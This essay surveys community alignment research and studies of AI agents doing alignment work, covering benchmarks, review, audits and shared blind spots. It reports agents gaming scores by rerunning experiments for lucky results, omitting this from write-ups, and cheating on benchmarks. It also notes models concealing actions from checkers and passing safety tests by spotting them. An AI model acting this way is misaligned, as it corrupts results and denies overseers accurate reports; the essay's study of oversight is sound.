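A standing community has time to develop skills and can apply what it learns from one project to the next. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build public alternatives to GPT-3. They released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models, and by early 2022 had trained a model with 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in 2023, with paid staff as well as volunteers.

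Some of EleutherAI's work addressed the lack of access that limits outside researchers. Its Pythia models, released in 2023, came with their training data and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Researchers without a company's resources can use them to study when a model acquires some behaviour. But people can also use public models and data to make AI more capable, so EleutherAI is also an example of Nate Soares's worry.

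EleutherAI's researchers also took up ARC's problem after the contest. They trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then tried to recover the right answers from the models' internal activity. This turns a theoretical worst case into an experiment that other people can repeat. A 2025 paper by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, listed by Arb Research, uses such models to study how to detect unusual behaviour. ARC later worked on a different open problem, formalizing the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. A clear description of the problem may have done more for later research than the $274,000 in awards.

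Smaller tools can spread too. Jacques helped build the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of writing about alignment. Jacques reports that someone on OpenAI's alignment team has used it, and believes Anthropic has used it for evaluations. The dataset also supplies the material for Stampy, a website that answers questions about AI safety. Use by other people is better evidence of value than the number of contributors, although this account comes from someone who helped build the dataset.

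Lists of open problems take even less work to produce. In late 2022 Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 concrete problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and rated the difficulty of each one. Such a list can replace some of a mentor's help, because it divides up the field and gives newcomers places to start. But it doesn't prevent two people from choosing the same problem or give them a way to check their answers. Priorities also change, as they did with sparse autoencoders, so anyone working from an old list needs advice from someone who knows which problems still matter.

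### Places to publish and discuss

The Alignment Forum gives researchers a permanent place for such discussions. It replaced an earlier forum from around 2015 and officially opened in October 2018, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference page about the site. Its founders wanted established researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to learn the field. The forum was still an important outlet in 2025, when Arb Research went through all of that year's posts for its review of AI safety research.

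In early 2019, LessWrong, which shares much of its content with the Alignment Forum, had many posts but little discussion. *The case for a bigger audience* compares three posts then featured on the home page, which averaged 19 comments, with six memorable posts from the site's early days, which averaged 179. The author worried that people would stop writing if they got so little response.

The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the author picked the early posts for being memorable. One reader replied that older posts on specialised topics in moral philosophy had drawn only about 25 comments each, so the newer posts may just have been harder to discuss. Another participant, who helped run the site, doubted that ten times as many comments would mean ten times as much progress, or even three times. The number of answers to clearly stated questions seemed a slightly better measure of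 progress, though people could easily learn to inflate it too.

Comments and votes don't provide the careful checking that Kowalski gave the Polymath8 paper. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned journal, want to pay people to do it. In *An Alignment Journal*, they say that researchers have too little reason to review one another's work, and that existing journals and conferences often lack suitable reviewers for theoretical work on alignment. The journal would also name its reviewers, which would give them some credit for work that usually brings very little.

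Reviewers would also write a short guide to each accepted paper, covering its contribution, its weaknesses and who should read it, which could help newcomers choose what to read. The editors hope to use language models to find checkable errors and identify possible reviewers, leaving people more time for judgements a program can't make. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed AI safety via debate, is on the advisory board, along with Scott Aaronson, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna.

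The announcement describes plans, so it can't show whether paid review will be faster or better. Riedel and MacKinlay acknowledge that the journal could fail by wasting researchers' time or by becoming another place to compete for status. They promise to publish how long reviews take, how much work reviewers do and how satisfied authors are, and to continue only if the community finds the journal useful. Those figures would make it easier to compare the journal with other ways of checking alignment research, though a quick review that satisfies the author can still miss a serious mistake.

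## Mixed teams of human researchers and AI research assistants in alignment

Riedel and MacKinlay hope language models will help people review alignment papers. At AI companies, models already help produce the research. An AI research assistant, or agent, is a language-model system that carries out research tasks such as coding, running experiments or drafting proofs. Most measurements of these systems come from ordinary AI research, which aims to make models more capable. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on alignment problems and compared the agents' ideas with those of experienced researchers. Chen was a fellow at Anthropic, where Kirchner works, and the agents ran mainly on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

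One of their ten problems was deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model that sometimes lies when someone pressures it. The agents had to find a way to train it to lie less often.

### Choosing the question and the test

People chose the ten problems, looking for widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show.

At OpenAI, too, people do most of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, sorted the output of the company's agents using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share, though researchers may not have asked for plans. OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers interviewed for it complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with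 a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

University scientists divide the work in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest directions, but when developing a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked for refinements or criticism.

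Chen and colleagues had to design their test carefully because the agents would be trying to raise the score. For each problem they used three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On each benchmark they calculated (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline), where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 gets 0.5, because it has closed half the gap between its baseline and a perfect score.

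They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on both of two benchmarks gets 0.5. If it closes 0.9 of the gap on one and 0.1 on the other, it gets only 0.3, and if it leaves either gap unchanged, it gets 0. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. They kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

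These precautions mattered. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Agents can write tests too, but a test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

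### Coding and running the experiments

Agents did all the coding and ran the experiments. Four of them surveyed earlier research, and then five worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program returned the score, and the agent tried again.

Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on its own earlier attempts, a forum where all five agents posted results, and a ranking of every method so far, with the code. This resembles Ought's relay, in which programmers had ten minutes to pick up a stranger's work. The agents did much better, probably because they could see from the scores which earlier code was worth extending. Ought's programmers often couldn't tell whether the program they had inherited worked.

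OpenAI's figures show how much success depends on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person two to four hours | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October |
| Work that takes a person four to eight hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October |
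| Watching training runs for problems | Not given | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25%, August to October |

Part of the rise since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Whether a 46 percent success rate is good enough depends on how long the work takes to check. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task and has to redo it whenever the agent fails, redoing it takes 1.62 hours on average (54 percent of three). Delegating therefore saves 1.38 hours, minus the time spent checking. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher saves about 53 minutes on average, but if it takes two hours, doing the task by hand is quicker. In general, delegating saves time only if checking takes a smaller fraction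 of the task's time than the agent's success rate. For a three-hour task with a 25 percent success rate, checking has to take less than 45 minutes. Researchers can often salvage part of a failed attempt, so the real limits are probably somewhat looser.

Newer models help researchers more, at least when success is measured by a number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task. Every participant had an AI system, so the study measured the difference between two models, not the full benefit of having an assistant.

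### Working out what the results mean

In the deception study, the agents learned from a program whether a method had worked. Most research has no such check, and AI assistants have done much worse without one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. With six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be harsh on answers that differ from their own. Still, MIT Technology Review identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues also used. The same model could improve a score that people had defined but could not work out for itself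 which evidence would answer a question.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that came between these two. Agents had a score to improve, but they had to invent a new training method to do it. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

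Both agents overstated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned these repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye's team therefore had to check every result.

Having the right idea wasn't enough either. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still didn't match it. In an earlier case study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), six agents handled successive stages of a machine-learning paper. Three of four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the agents tended to drift from the plan as the work got harder. Epoch AI has also tried the strongest public models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*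 (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Writing up and reviewing

Chen and colleagues found a partial remedy for misleading write-ups. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and reasons, with at least five references. The system then froze the text so the agent could not change it after seeing the score. This gives readers a reliable description of what the agent set out to do, but the agent can still rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier result.

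Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the code before it ran. It rejected methods that used test questions as training data or took answers from a stronger model. Another reviewer compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. An agent that edited its code needed new approval.

Even so, the researchers had to exclude 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, as Owen and Bye's had done, and others built training data to imitate a benchmark. The 2.4 percent covers only detected cheating, and AI systems have sometimes concealed what they were doing from the people or programs checking them.

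### How the agents compared with researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

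The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, in an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of two percentage points, the top score among 150 equally good methods will be about five points too high.

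But luck can't explain the whole improvement. On all ten problems, the agents' leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations. In an early trial on a much stronger model, an agent trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model's alignment scores, but the researchers measured this only on the ten problems.

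The agents were also cheap. Each used about $4 of AI services an hour, so running five of them for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding processors. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. However, every agent had read a survey of work by human researchers, and people had already chosen the problems and how to score them. For these problems, deciding what to measure may have been a more valuable human contribution than suggesting ideas.

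Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers already know how to measure. They contrast these with eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's contest, where nobody has a benchmark that could replace the experts looking for counterexamples.

### Contributors that don't tire

Some of the difficulties that mathematicians had with open collaboration hardly affect AI assistants. In another part of the study, a dozen agents worked for a week on each of two larger models. The agents didn't run out of free time or need a publication for tenure. If one stops, its operators can start another.

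Researchers who supervise agents still get tired and still have careers to build. At OpenAI, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. If each agent workday produced something that took half an hour to review, a researcher would spend almost three hours a day reviewing. Reviewing rarely earns authorship, and a mixed team needs much more of it, so credit remains a problem, mainly for reviewers.

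Review was already a bottleneck in large mathematical projects. With ten times as many submissions, a project that needed 50 hours of review a week would need 500, unless it could automate the checking. Chen and colleagues could automate most of their checking because a program produced the scores. Reviewing all 1,601 runs by hand, at an hour each, would have taken one person 40 working weeks.

Some errors will get through when people publish faster than they can check. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematics manuscripts it had released the day before, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. Mathematicians can quickly settle whether an argument is correct, and many of the results came with formal proofs. Alignment researchers usually have to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion,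 which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

### When copies make the same mistake

Gowers wanted a crowd because different people know different things. That reason doesn't apply to a hundred copies of one model, which all have the same knowledge. Their answers can still differ if their instructions or random choices differ, but the copies are likely to share blind spots. They may also share good ideas, as the two groups that used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in quantum cryptography discovered.

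Shared blind spots limit how much extra reviewers can help. Suppose each reviewer misses a fifth of serious errors. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, fewer than 1 percent of those errors will get past all three. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the errors each copy misses are missed by every copy, at least 10 percent will get through, even with a thousand copies.

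In the alignment experiment, Opus 4.8 both wrote the code and reviewed it. The separate scoring program and the hidden benchmark offered some protection because neither depended on the reviewer's opinion, but other teams may have less protection. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people at leading AI companies increasingly use AI to write code, write tests for it and check it. If a model misunderstands what a program is for, it may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass.

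Using models from several companies should help, but the models have learned from much of the same text, and their developers often train them in similar ways. Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about training on human approval. Suppose a model makes a hundred kinds of error, of which reviewers can recognise ninety. Because reviewers mark down the errors they recognise, training may remove most of those ninety kinds but leave the other ten. The model's work then improves a great deal, but reviewers may trust it too much because they find almost nothing wrong with it.

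People also share blind spots, so a crowd's errors aren't independent either. Most entries in ARC's contest resembled one another, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an "aether" that carried light waves. Researchers could measure how much more varied a crowd's errors are than those of a set of AI agents by giving both groups the same flawed papers and comparing which flaws each missed.

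Chen and colleagues measured the variety of their agents' ideas by sorting the methods into families and calculating how evenly the agents spread their attempts among them. Variety stayed about the same or fell slightly as scores rose, and agents that explored more widely did no better. Variety may matter little for improving a known score, but it probably matters more for noticing that the score is misleading, which their measure doesn't cover.

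Shared assumptions can also make the overall conclusion wrong even when every individual result is correct. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. But if it passes whenever it can tell a test from real use, and all five tests contain the same clue, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of mistake will get harder to spot as agents produce more evidence, because people will have more connections to check.

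### Three ways to divide the work

A mixed team can leave different decisions to its agents, and each arrangement depends on people being able to do a different job well.

| Arrangement | What people mainly do | What has to be reliable | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set tasks and AI carries them out | Write instructions and check each result | The instructions and the record of what the agent did | A poor choice hidden in the details |
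| AI proposes and people select | Compare proposals | People's judgement or the score they use | A persuasive proposal that is wrong |
| AI does both and people audit | Examine a sample of the work | The auditors' ability to recognise errors | A mistake that no auditor recognises |

Work is easiest to trust when people set the tasks, because they know what they asked for and can often tell whether they got it. The success rates from OpenAI mostly describe such work. But a task that looks routine may require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues mention the search for ways to make a model misbehave, in which an agent has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation. If the agent reports only that it found no problems, the researcher can't tell whether it looked in the right places. The agent therefore has to record its choices along with its results, and somebody has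 to read that record.

Letting AI make the proposals saves more time, but only if people can pick out the good ones. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals are good, and reviewers accept 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. They will accept 13 or 14 proposals, only 4 of them good. If the agents learn to make bad proposals more convincing, so that reviewers accept 20 percent of them, the reviewers will accept 23 proposals, still with only 4 good ones. They may be more satisfied with the agents' work even though more of what they approve is bad.

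A trustworthy score makes selection much easier. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Their experiment supports this division of work for failures that existing benchmarks measure well. For open-ended questions, the team needs experts who could recognise a good answer, as the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could. Those authors had already spent a long time on the same question, which a team would hope to avoid.

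In the third arrangement, agents both choose and answer the questions, and people check only some of the results. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role to that of a funding body evaluating the research it has paid for. Companies are moving in this direction. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, with human supervision. This is still some way from an arrangement in which people only check results.

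Random audits catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. If ten of 1,000 results have a serious flaw, auditors who examine 50 at random have only about a 40 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. If all the agents share a fault that spoils 200 results, the sample will almost certainly include several, but the auditors still have to recognise them. A team could test how well auditors recognise errors by planting known mistakes and counting how many they find, though it can plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

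A missed error also matters more in alignment than in most sciences. Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because a company may release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the mistake. If each generation of agents also helps to assess the next, the error may carry over. Chen and colleagues' later experiment doesn't really contradict this argument, because its benchmarks meant that people didn't have to make the hardest judgements.

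A team can use different arrangements for different parts of a study. In the deception study, people could keep control of the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and audit only a sample of the code. They might need to read much more closely before concluding that the trained model is safe to use.

Open collaborations could supply some of the auditors. The Equational Theories Project could accept proofs from strangers because Lean checked them. Alignment experiments have no equivalent of Lean, but outside reviewers who don't use the research team's model and work for a different employer would at least be less likely to share that model's errors. This is an inference from mathematics and from contests such as the Inverse Scaling Prize. The reviewers would need the code, the agents' records and the unsuccessful runs as well as the finished paper.
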